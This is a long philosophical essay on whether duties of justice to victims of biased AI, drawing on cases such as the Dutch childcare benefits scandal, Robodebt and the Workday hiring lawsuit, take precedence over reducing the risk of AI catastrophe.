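# Does justice require fixing biased AI before reducing the risk of AI catastrophe?

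## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Two moral concerns about artificial intelligence (AI) often compete for money, staff and political attention. One is the harm that AI systems already do, above all through AI bias, which is systematic disadvantage that a system imposes on members of a group without adequate justification. The other is the chance that more capable systems will cause a catastrophe that kills or disempowers a large part of humanity. Some critics hold that fixing bias must come first. The philosophical version of their argument rests on an old distinction between justice and beneficence. On this view, ending and repairing unjust treatment is a duty of justice, preventing a remote disaster is at most a duty of beneficence, and justice takes precedence.

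In a hypothetical example, a benefits office uses a model to score claimants for fraud. The model learned from past investigations, and it flags honest claimants from one ethnic minority far more often than other honest claimants. Officials stop payments to the people it flags and demand money back. Each of those people can name the office that made the decision, the date and the sum. In AI policy, the office is called a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system on people, and the organisation that built the model is called its developer.

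Now suppose a developer is training a new model and admits that the model might cause a catastrophe. Some developers' leaders have come close to saying this. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) recall in *AI and the falling sky*, a paper in the Journal of Medical Ethics, that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. So far nobody has suffered from the training run in the example, and perhaps nobody ever will.

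Suppose a government has enough inspectors to properly fix the problems at the benefits office or supervise the developer, but not both. The flagged claimants already have a grievance, while the people the developer exposes to danger have, at most, a risk. Whether that difference settles where the inspectors should go depends on what justice and beneficence are.

### Justice and beneficence

Beneficence is a wider idea than justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* defines it to include all norms, dispositions and actions that aim at the good of other people, and notes that rules of beneficence often require someone to prevent or remove possible harms. Lowering the odds of an AI catastrophe plainly fits this definition, and so does rescuing the claimants from a bad model. Good effects alone therefore can't distinguish a duty of justice.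 On the simplest definition, a duty of justice is a duty to give particular people what they are due, so that anyone who fails in it wrongs them.

Philosophers usually distinguish duties of justice from duties of beneficence by four features. First, a duty of justice is directed, meaning that the agent owes it to someone, who has grounds for complaint if the agent breaks it. A flagged claimant can complain to the office as a victim, but an appalled neighbour cannot. On the usual view, beneficence gives no particular person such a claim, so a donor who gives to flood relief does not wrong famine victims. Second, a duty of justice is supposed to be perfect, which means that it binds on every occasion. The office does not fulfil its duty if it treats the minority fairly only on most days. The donor's duty is imperfect, which leaves some choice about when, how and for whom to act.

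Another mark of duties of justice is that they can be enforced. A court may order the office to repay the money, whereas rules of beneficence rarely give grounds for legal punishment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some jurisdictions do punish people who fail to rescue a stranger. The last mark is stringency, or how much it takes to outweigh a duty. On most views, duties of justice are harder to outweigh than duties of beneficence, but they need not be absolute. They can be pro tanto duties, which have real weight but can still be outweighed by other considerations. In *Justice and Beneficence*, the philosopher Pablo Gilabert imagines a debtor whose only chance of meeting tomorrow's payment is to sell his home and bet everything at a casino tonight. Repaying a loan is a standard duty of justice, but he need not go to the casino.

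Much of this vocabulary comes from Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he treated the duty not to borrow money on a false promise as perfect and the duty to help people in need as imperfect. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he added that other people may compel someone to meet a duty of right, but nobody can compel a duty of virtue, and he counted beneficence as a duty of virtue. He thought everyone must help others according to their means, but that no rule settles in advance how much.

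In chapter 5 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill redefined "perfect" and "imperfect" obligations in terms of rights. A perfect obligation gives some person a right, and an imperfect one does not. Justice then covers whatever an individual can claim from others as a moral right, which does not include their generosity. Mill thought justice weighs more because its rules protect the essentials of human well-being, above all security, so breaking them usually does the most damage. But his view does not easily support the claim that justice should win regardless of consequences. His whole theory rests on the principle of utility, itself a demanding principle of beneficence, and in the same chapter he accepted that it can be a duty to steal food or medicine to save a life.

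Since then philosophers have multiplied the proposed marks without agreeing on any of them. Gilabert counts seven: that justice gives people their due, forbids harm where beneficence requires help, is perfect, is enforceable, answers to rights, belongs to institutions where beneficence belongs to individuals, and holds only among people who share a state or a system of economic cooperation. Stringency is not one of the seven. It appears instead among the five conditions that he sets for a good account of justice and uses to judge the marks:

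- It should capture the stringency of justice, the fact that its demands normally override others.
- It should leave substantive disputes about justice open instead of settling them by definition.
- It should be determinate enough to apply.
- It should help people criticise existing practices and institutions.
- It should make the stakes of practical questions clearer.

None of the seven marks passes every test. The idea that justice is perfect and beneficence imperfect does not fit a government's duties on health programmes. A government has a perfect duty not to shut residents out of existing programmes because of their race, and an imperfect duty to create new ones, because many different programmes would do. Gilabert regards both as duties of justice. The idea that justice only forbids harm does worse, because building it into the definition rules out, without argument, that the rich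 could owe the destitute positive help as a matter of justice. People who disagree will reject the definition. Gilabert also finds "giving people their due" too loose, because a friend who breaks a promise to come to the cinema fails to give someone their due but hardly commits an injustice.

He proposes that duties of justice secure people's access to important goods to which they have a right, and that enforcing these duties is prima facie justified, though costs or feasibility may count against it in a given case. The benefits claimants easily meet this standard, since income is an important good and the office took it from them on a false accusation. By the same standard, a duty to reduce catastrophic risk could still be a duty of justice even if it left a good deal of latitude and no institution existed to enforce it. Defining justice as the redress of past harms to known victims would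 exclude the developer's gamble without argument, which the condition about open disputes is meant to prevent.

### The argument, step by step

With these terms the argument for putting bias first runs as follows.

1. Organisations that deploy biased AI systems wrong identifiable people, and they owe those people an end to the treatment and repair.
2. These duties to stop and repair are duties of justice.
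3. A duty to reduce the risk of a speculative AI catastrophe is only a duty of beneficence.
4. When a duty of justice conflicts with a duty of beneficence, the duty of justice takes precedence.
5. So, when the two conflict, stopping and repairing AI bias comes before reducing the risk of AI catastrophe.

"Repair" in premise 1 means what philosophers call rectification, which includes reversing a wrong's effects, compensating for what can't be reversed, and acknowledging what happened. For the benefits office, it would mean restoring the payments, covering the rent a family missed in the meantime, and admitting that the accusation was false. A wronged claimant's case for repair has all four marks of justice, so premise 2 is hard to reject if premise 1 is true. The documented cases of bias are relevant to premise 1.

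Most of the difficulty is in premises 3 and 4. The word "speculative" in premise 3 suggests that the catastrophe may be too uncertain to create a strict duty. The word "only" adds the claim that no particular person can demand, as their due, that the risk be reduced. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

Premise 3 also sounds more plausible about some agents than about others. A foundation that declines to fund safety research neither runs the unjust system nor creates the risk, so its duty, if it has one, looks like ordinary beneficence. The developer, by contrast, is creating the danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Bernard Gert held that helping others is a moral ideal and not a general obligation, but he insisted on strict rules against causing harm. On his view, the foundation's grant would be praiseworthy but optional, while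 a developer that caused a catastrophe would have broken one of the most basic moral rules. Whether the developer already breaks such a rule by creating the chance of catastrophe is a question for the ethics of risk. Premise 3 therefore cannot rest on the general claim that preventing disasters is a kind of helping.

"Takes precedence" in premise 4 has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, any duty of justice overrides any duty of beneficence, however small the injustice and however large the good. On the weak reading, justice normally takes priority, with exceptions as the stakes rise. The weak reading is much easier to believe, but it leaves a gap in the argument, because a catastrophe that could kill billions is the most likely exception. A defender who adopts it must add that AI catastrophe is not an exception, perhaps because its probability is too low. The strong reading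 avoids this gap, but it relies on a principle that few people would accept about rescue in general, and that Mill rejected.

If stringency is part of what makes a duty one of justice, it would also be circular to classify preventing catastrophe as beneficence because it is less stringent, and then conclude that it is less stringent because it is beneficence. The classification needs some other basis, such as whether anyone has a right to the protection.

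The argument is also conditional on the two duties competing. It doesn't apply where one measure serves both purposes, or where different agents owe the two duties and each can act without hindering the other. For example, the benefits office can switch off its model without taking engineers away from the developer.

### What the critics say themselves

The argument is a reconstruction, and no critic discussed here states all five steps. Most of the people whose views it is meant to capture do not use "justice" and "beneficence" in this technical way. They agree that present harm should take priority, but give quite different reasons.

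Joy Buolamwini, an AI researcher, found that face detection software did not register her face until she put on a white mask. She founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight for people who have experienced algorithmic discrimination, as IEEE Spectrum (2024) reported. Her essay *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2023, describes systems that falsely mark people as criminal suspects, police robots, and self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians. Such systems can kill without being superintelligent, and she judged them more dangerous than hypothetical sentient machines because they are real. Her argument provides the main factual claim in premise 1 and reaches something close to the conclusion, but it compares dangers and does not use premises 2 or 4. If evidence showed that a catastrophe was likely, her stated reason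 would lose its force, whereas an argument from the stringency of justice is supposed to depend less on the odds.

Other critics deny that there is anything to rank. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, called AI's power to wipe out humanity imagined, and named wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat. If they are right, there is no duty to prevent catastrophe for justice to outrank, and premises 3 and 4 are unnecessary. Daily Maverick's *Forget future existential threats* (2026), an opinion piece on AI and violence against women, cites the computer scientist Timnit Gebru for the view that AI companies stir up fears of extinction to avoid discussing the harm they do now. That may be true of some companies, and it would justify suspicion of their warnings.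 But a self-serving warning can still be correct, and the companies' motives don't show which duty comes first.

The Chicago Crusader's *Outlaw AI's 'Jim Code' Now*, an editorial of October 2026, comes closer to the argument because it accepts both dangers. It backs the researchers who warn that AI could kill everyone and the members of Congress who want to ban superintelligence, and adds that "Black Chicago cannot wait on the end of the world." It complains that Illinois's new law on independent AI audits covers only the risk that machines might end the world, and leaves out lending, policing and medicine. This is a real choice about the scope of one audit regime. But the editorial's remedy is to start the audits sooner and extend them to lending and policing, so even this critic wants both dangers addressed and supplies no equivalent of premise 4.

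Among academic critics, Jecker and colleagues give the most support to the first half of the argument. They describe algorithmic bias in medicine, criminal justice, hiring and education as a harm that falls on socially marginalised people now, and they want the transition to a more AI-centred society to be fair to those groups. They also come close to premise 3. In response to the comparison between longtermists and abolitionists, they remark that if AI eliminates humanity, the people who therefore never exist are not wronged. This supports premise 3 only in part, because extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time. Jecker and colleagues do not claim that bias comes first. They propose to take the risk of extinction seriously "alongside" other urgent concerns, and in a shorter companion piece, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, they ask for attention to AI justice as well as AI safety.

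Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) do make a claim about order in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*. They argue that AI ethics gives too much attention to speculative future beings and too little to people whom deployed systems already harm, and they describe their central concern as "sequencing and proportionality". They also demand accountability and redress, which is the repair half of premise 1. However, they are criticizing the debate over robot rights, meaning moral or legal protections that machines might one day deserve. Their view that institutions should put documented harms ahead of uncertain ones also applies to AI catastrophe. Their deeper principle, that the moral status of machines must come second to human welfare, does not apply, because the victims of an AI catastrophe would be human.

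Their figures also do not apply to catastrophic risk, because the data include no research on it. They compared 9,694 publications on robot rights and machine moral status with 8,769 on reducing bias, and found that the bias literature had about three times as many grants per publication (0.434 against 0.143) and far more links to policy documents (902 against 136). Because the publication counts were similar but the institutional uptake was not, they inferred a blind spot. An at least equally natural conclusion is that funders and policymakers already favour work on bias over work on robot rights. They also deny that attention to speculative questions must displace attention to present harm.

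The philosophers Barrett and Schmidt (2022) give the clearest statement of the whole worry in *Longtermist political philosophy*, though they do not endorse it. They examine longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and note that its standard defence appeals to beneficence. They write that justice is something people owe to someone, while the reasons to benefit possible people in the far future appear impersonal. This is close to premise 3. They then raise the objection that society should deal with ongoing and historical injustice first, and mention John Rawls's view that justice is the first virtue of institutions, which points towards premise 4.

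They go on to weaken each part. Some work on AI safety may also reduce algorithmic discrimination, which would shrink the conflict. People may have duties to promote justice as well as duties to treat particular others justly. If pressing a button would end injustice in a distant country, it seems one ought to press it, whatever one owes the people there. People alive now may also owe future generations something as a matter of justice, although it is harder to see how they could owe it to anyone to bring them into existence. The doubts about who could hold a claim concern possible people in the far future. A catastrophe in the coming decades would harm people who are alive today, including the flagged claimants, so the view that nobody in particular has a claim needs a separate defence in their case.

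## Why is biased AI a matter of justice, and what does repair require?

The benefits office case makes premises 1 and 2 look easy to defend, because officials took money from honest people on a false accusation. They are harder to defend for bias in general, because a model has no contempt for anyone, and often nobody who built or bought it wanted to harm the group it disadvantages. A defender of premise 1 has to explain why members of that group were wronged rather than unlucky.

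### What makes discrimination wrong

Some philosophers think discrimination is wrong because of the discriminator's attitudes. Richard Arneson, for example, has argued that discrimination is wrong in itself when it comes from unwarranted animus or prejudice. If this were the only way discrimination could be wrong, premise 1 would fail for most biased AI, since a hiring model that nobody designed to exclude disabled people doesn't reflect anyone's prejudice. In much of the recent literature, however, discrimination can be wrong without intent.

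In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that it is wrong to draw distinctions among people when doing so demeans any of them. To demean people is to treat them as having lesser moral worth, which requires some power or status over them. Whether an act demeans depends on its meaning in its social setting, regardless of what the agent intended or the victim felt. A headteacher who seats pupils by surname demeans nobody, but one who seats them by race does, because of what racial segregation has meant. So an official who puts nationality into a fraud model marks foreigners as suspects, even if she only wants accuracy.

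Hellman's account works less well for a model that found its own proxy for ethnicity, such as a pattern of postcodes, without anyone noticing. If nobody knows that the model sorts people by ethnicity, it is hard to see what the sorting expresses. Even if the office starts to demean people when it learns of the disparity and carries on, the people it flagged before then have no claim of this kind. Hellman's later paper on indirect discrimination (2018) fills part of this gap. She argues that people have a reason not to compound an earlier injustice, which they do when they treat its effects as grounds for more disadvantage. One of her examples is an insurer that charges battered women more because they are more likely to be injured or killed.

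Sophia Moreau's *Faces of Inequality* (2020) argues that discrimination fails to treat people as equals, and that it can do so in three ways. It can subordinate them to others, deny them freedoms that everyone should have, or deny them goods they need to take part in society as equals. The freedoms she means are freedoms of deliberation, such as deciding where to live or which job to seek without having to weigh how others will react to one's race or sex. A member of the flagged minority who gives up a benefit because applying might trigger an investigation has lost a freedom of this sort. None of these wrongs depends on intent, and Moreau thinks that people who discriminate without meaning to are often negligent. This standard is demanding for AI deployers, who could not plead ignorance if they had never measured their models' errors by group.

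Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. Roughly, it is wrong when it gives people worse prospects without justification, and worse if they were already badly off. This account easily covers accidental bias, but it requires a comparison with some alternative. If the officials whom the fraud model replaced were even harsher on the minority, the model has improved the group's prospects. The defender of premise 1 can answer that the right comparison is with a fair system the office could have used, and that the office gets no credit for having treated the minority worse before.

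The harm account covers the most cases but gives premise 2 the weakest support. If bias is wrong only because it makes people worse off, it counts in the same way as any other harm, and a catastrophe would make people far worse off. Hellman and Moreau explain better why a claimant has a complaint of her own, since both hold that the discriminator denies her a standing she is entitled to. Critics who want every biased system to count, and every instance to create a special claim, have to combine the accounts. Nothing obviously prevents this, but some cases of bias will then support the argument for putting justice first much better than others.

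### Three cases

Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and many of them lost their homes or jobs. IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* reported that officials had used dual nationality and foreign origin as signs of possible fraud. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority similarly found that a system that automatically picked out risky applications for staff to check had used, among other things, whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Parents could then lose a whole year's benefit over a small mistake and had to pay back large sums.

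The Dutch state does not dispute that it wronged them. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a February letter to parliament, refers to "unprecedented injustice" by the government. Some 69,000 people had come forward by the end of 2023, and the government has recognised just over 43,000 of them as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), a government web page. Each receives at least €30,000, and the average is just over €40,000. A parliamentary answer reproduced on berthub.eu puts the total at more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025.

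Many families are still waiting. The basic payment doesn't cover a lost house or business, so parents can claim for additional damage. By 1 June 2026 more than 20,000 had done so, and the ministry expected 26,000 in total. By March it had compensated about 3,300. The cabinet wants to finish by the end of 2027, but in September the foundation handling most of these claims was completing about 300 a month when it needed to complete at least 675, as Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported.

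The figure of 43,000 is not a count of the people harmed by a biased algorithm. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 3 July 2026) sets out five criteria for deciding whether officials had been prejudiced against a parent, including stopping the benefit without an individual assessment and refusing it over the slightest irregularity. None of the five mentions nationality, and a parent can also qualify on other grounds. So the state has conceded that it wronged tens of thousands of parents, but it has not established how many the system singled out because of their origin.

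Australia's Robodebt scheme did comparable damage without depending on group bias. From 2015 to 2019 the government looked for overpaid welfare using a simple automated calculation, much cruder than machine learning. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had declared. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while out of work, would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, even when she had truthfully declared no income. She had to disprove the resulting debt or repay it.

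In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement and put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of that from about 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

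Each victim of Robodebt has a claim because the state, with no legal basis, demanded money that she did not owe. Her claim does not depend on how the state treated other groups. If the benefits office in the earlier example had falsely accused the same proportion of every ethnic group, each person falsely accused would have the same claim. Much of what makes the Dutch scandal so grave is also wrong regardless of how other groups were treated. An organisation can therefore pass every test of equality between groups and still wrong hundreds of thousands of people, so fixing bias is only part of what justice requires of automated systems already in use.

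Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used recruitment software from Workday. They all rejected him, sometimes within minutes and once at about 1:30 in the morning, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. In February 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California. His case relies on disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, regardless of intent. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, as ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reported, but in July 2024 she let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. No court has yet decided whether anyone wronged him.

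In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective claim for age discrimination, open to people who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020, when they were 40 or older. More than 15,000 joined. In June 2026 she rejected most of another attempt to dismiss the case, though lawyers at Duane Morris stressed that this was not a final ruling on the merits. In September the plaintiffs asked for class status covering age, sex, disability and race. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed the request on 10 November and moved to break up the age collective, arguing that there was no evidence that Workday's AI had scored its members. The class hearing is due in March 2027.

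If the plaintiffs are right, the scale of the software adds to the wrong. Kathleen Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary rejection by one employer need not wrong an applicant, because she can try elsewhere, but that one system used across a whole sector can shut the same people out everywhere. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, but that each customer decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them, which would make the exclusion less uniform. It also told ITPro that its tools look only at job qualifications and never at protected traits. That defence is weaker than it sounds because, as Karthikeyan and Boudourides point out, a model can often infer a trait that its designers removed from other variables that go with it. For example, the recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned marked down graduates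 of women's colleges. Lin has let the plaintiffs pursue the claim that Workday's software penalises gaps in employment, which illness or disability often causes.

### When unequal errors are not unjust

Critics of AI often move quickly from showing a disparity to claiming a wrong, which is much harder to measure. Karthikeyan and Boudourides list COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, among their documented harms. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS had labelled about 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, against about 23% of the white defendants who did not. ProPublica's figures were accurate, but the company behind COMPAS replied, also with accurate figures, that similar proportions of high-scoring Black and white defendants reoffended, so a high score meant much the same for both groups.

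The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained how this can happen in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). In terms of the fraud model, let p be the base rate, the share of a group that commits fraud. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who really did commit fraud. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of fraudsters whom the model misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest people whom it flags. In a group of N people the model flags p × (1 − FNR) × N fraudsters and (1 − p) × FPR × N honest people. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of honest people to fraudsters among those flagged is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting these together and rearranging gives:

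FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

So if two groups have different base rates, and the model's flags are equally reliable for both and catch the same share of fraudsters, the false positive rates must differ. The only exception is a model whose flags are never wrong. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, for example:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claimants who commit fraud | 500 | 200 |
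| Fraudsters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 20% | 5% |

An honest member of group A is four times as likely to face a false accusation as an honest member of group B, although 80% of flags are correct in both groups. The office could equalise the rates of false accusation by flagging 160 honest members of group B instead of 40. But then only half the flags in group B would be correct, 120 more honest people would face an accusation, and nobody in group A would be better off. The office could instead lower group A's rate to 5% while keeping 80% of the group's flags correct, but it would catch only 100 of the group's 500 fraudsters.

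Claimants cannot have a right to equality on all these measures at once, because nobody can have a right to the impossible. Philosophers disagree about whether claimants have a right to equality on any one measure. Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) imagines people who each carry a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads and who are randomly divided between two rooms. A forecaster predicts each toss from the label. She uses the best possible evidence and treats everyone alike, yet her error rates can differ between the rooms because one happens to hold more coins that are close to even. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates are not in themselves unfair. Hellman had argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that a gap in error rates is at least a sign of possible unfairness, because error rates bear on what the office should do,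 while the reliability of a flag bears on what it should believe.

Even if Hedden is right, each honest person in group A can still object that a 20% chance of a false accusation is too high for anyone, or that the office should have examined her file before it stopped her payments. These are claims to decent treatment, like those of the Robodebt victims. The arithmetic does not undermine them, because the office can satisfy them for everyone. But it does undermine the inference that a gap in error rates alone shows that a right was violated.

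Critics can reply that the base rates may be a product of injustice, for instance because the records are wrong. Suppose that 200 people in each group commit fraud, but that investigators were stricter with group A and recorded 300 of its honest members as fraudsters over things like a missing signature. The model learns from these records and, measured against them, performs exactly as in the table. If it catches 80% of both the real and the falsely recorded fraudsters, it flags 240 of those 300 people, in addition to the 100 honest people flagged in the table. The true false positive rate in group A is then 340 out of 800, or 42.5%, and only 32% of the flags are correct. The test that seemed to show the model was fair therefore missed most of the injustice. This is a realistic worry for a benefits agency that treated the slightest irregularity as grounds for refusal.

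In other cases the records are accurate and the difference is real, but it has an unjust cause, such as poverty resulting from earlier discrimination. Hellman's point about compounding injustice applies here, since using the prediction may add to the original wrong. But the office may not have committed that wrong, and it may have no fairer way to find fraud. The flagged person's strongest complaint may then be against the state as a whole for that poverty. Premise 1 is secure where an organisation falsely accused people, applied a different standard to them or ignored errors it could have found, but much less secure where the only evidence is a disparity.

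### Repair, step by step

Where an organisation has wronged people, its first duty is to stop. This duty usually falls on the deployer, which can switch the system off, but a developer that knows of the wrong and keeps supplying the system shares it. If neither acts, a regulator can make them. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement that banned Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using facial recognition for five years, after its system had falsely identified customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The order also required Rite Aid to delete photographs and the models built from them. Stopping is more urgent than the other steps because every day of delay adds victims.

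The organisation must then reverse its decisions. Usually only the body that made a decision can reverse it. The Dutch government has returned all the childcare benefit that it wrongly collected from recognised parents, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), and Australia refunded the Robodebt payments. But Workday cannot give Mobley a job at another company, and the employers filled those vacancies long ago. Where reversal is impossible, repair has to rely more on compensation.

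Whoever was at fault owes compensation for losses that a refund doesn't cover. Working out those losses can take a long time. In the Dutch benefits scandal, a parent who wants more than the standard amounts for a lost business or lasting illness can ask for an individual calculation, but she must then show that the scandal caused the loss, and the result can be lower than the standard offer.

Acknowledging a wrong is a separate step from paying compensation, and only the wrongdoer can do it. An organisation can pay to end a lawsuit while denying that it did anything wrong, which leaves a person falsely accused of fraud with money but still a damaged reputation. *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the official progress report on the Dutch recovery operation, lists recognising the injustice first among the operation's aims and compensation later.

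The last step in repair is to prevent a recurrence. Deployers are responsible for their own systems, and legislatures for the rules that govern them. A Dutch state commission has produced a discrimination test for public bodies, but the interior minister has confirmed that it will stay voluntary, although the national coordinator against discrimination has called for it to be compulsory. Prevention mostly protects people nobody can yet identify, which is a difficulty for the argument that justice requires fixing biased AI first. Critics who count prevention as a duty of justice already accept that unidentified people can have a claim to protection, so they cannot dismiss a duty to prevent catastrophe merely because its beneficiaries are unidentified.

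### Where repair fails

Premise 1 concerns identifiable people, but often nobody identifies them. A rejected applicant rarely learns whether software ranked her, let alone how it would have ranked her if she had been younger. This is now a legal obstacle in *Mobley*, because members of the age collective must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Companies seldom volunteer the information. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told US investors in regulatory filings, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

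Compensation can also go to people who were not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relayed an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and that this had slowed help for the real ones. The state secretary responsible called the account incorrect and incomplete. She said that the only way to check was to repeat every assessment, and refused to do so because it would put parents through more uncertainty. Requiring strict proof delays or excludes some real victims, but generous rules take up scarce staff time on people who may have no claim.

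Developers and deployers can also each deny responsibility for biased decisions. Workday, which job applicants are suing, describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Two different companies built the three features in dispute, and Workday's customers configured them. An employer could answer that it relied on the vendor's assurances and could not inspect the model. Each excuse is partly true, and if both succeed, the applicant has no one to claim against. It seems fairer to let her recover from either the vendor or the employer and leave them to divide the cost, because they can settle their shares by contract and she cannot. The ruling that Workday may count as the employers' agent is a step in this direction.

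Repair can also come too late. About 9,000 Dutch parents were waiting for a committee that assesses actual damage case by case, and the ministry estimated that the committee would have needed another ten to twenty years. The ministry asked them to move to faster routes with standard amounts. Parents can also go to court over missed deadlines, and judges have ordered the state to pay penalties. But in June 2026 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, concluded that these penalties no longer work as an incentive. Although enforceability is one of the marks of a duty of justice, court enforcement did not end these families' wait.

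Delay is worst for children, because no payment can give them a different childhood. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to three children of one victim. The children were born in 2006, 2008 and 2010, so two are now adults. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, raised the ruling with the government in parliamentary questions a week later. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, the mother had received €197,092, all of which she said went on debts, and the children had received a few thousand euros each under a separate scheme. The court treated the family as an exceptional case, so other children cannot rely on the ruling automatically.

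### Algorithmic reparation

Rectification of this kind deals with what a particular organisation did to particular people, not with the unequal base rates that earlier injustice left behind. Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang proposed a remedy for these in *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021). They object that most work on fairness tries to make algorithms neutral in a society that is not, so the algorithms pass on existing inequalities. They want designers to build systems that actively help to undo those inequalities. Wonyoung So and colleagues applied the idea to home loans in *Beyond Fairness* (2022). American lenders and government agencies long shut Black families out of mortgages, which left their descendants with less wealth, and an accurate credit model counts that against them. *Beyond Fairness* calls for lending models that take account of this history, and points to special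 purpose credit programmes, which US law allows lenders to set up for disadvantaged groups.

These proposals are a reasonable answer to Chouldechova's identity, because they try to change the base rates instead of arguing about which error rate to equalise. But it is less clear who owes them to whom. A family that a lender turned away in 1950 had a claim against that lender. Their grandson's claim against a bank founded in 2010 is harder to establish, and where loans or jobs are scarce, favouring him may disadvantage another applicant who did nothing wrong. Most plausibly, society owes the debt through its public institutions, which took part in the original exclusion and still exist. Algorithmic reparation would then be a duty of justice, but, like Gilabert's example of creating new health programmes, many different schemes would satisfy it, and no single borrower could insist on any of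 them. It therefore lacks much of what made the falsely accused claimant's case so strong, and critics who want it to come before everything else need a further argument.

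## Why would a duty of justice come before a duty of beneficence?

The people whom the benefits office falsely accused can demand repair as a matter of justice. According to premise 4, their claim takes precedence over any conflicting duty of beneficence. Many political philosophers assume something like this, usually referring to the opening pages of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls calls justice "the first virtue of social institutions" and says that just as people must give up an untrue theory, however elegant, they must reform or abolish unjust institutions, however efficient. He adds that a society may tolerate an injustice only to avoid a greater one. If that were literally true, no amount of good could justify leaving the claimants without their money, unless paying them would cause a worse injustice.

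But Rawls concedes that these statements are no doubt "expressed too strongly". In *Social Beneficence*, Jacob Barrett (2022) argues that later philosophers have kept the assumption without properly defending it. Gilabert, for instance, builds stringency into his conditions for a good account of justice instead of arguing for it. Barrett thinks that beneficence matters more than people suppose, including as a virtue of institutions, not that justice matters less.

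*Against Samaritan Laws* (Melkevik 2018) quotes an older defence from Adam Smith, who calls justice the "main pillar" of society and beneficence an ornament. He thought a society can survive without much kindness, but not if its members freely injure one another. This is a good reason to enforce rules against theft and violence before encouraging generosity. But an AI catastrophe that killed or disempowered most people would also destroy society, so a defender of premise 4 needs a reason that doesn't depend on society's survival.

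### Ross's ranking of duties

The philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) argues in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* that people have several basic duties, which do not all reduce to producing as much good as possible. He calls them prima facie duties, roughly what philosophers now call pro tanto duties. A duty of reparation rests on one's own earlier wrongful act, and a duty of non-maleficence is a duty not to injure others. A duty of beneficence rests only on the fact that there are beings whose lives one could improve.

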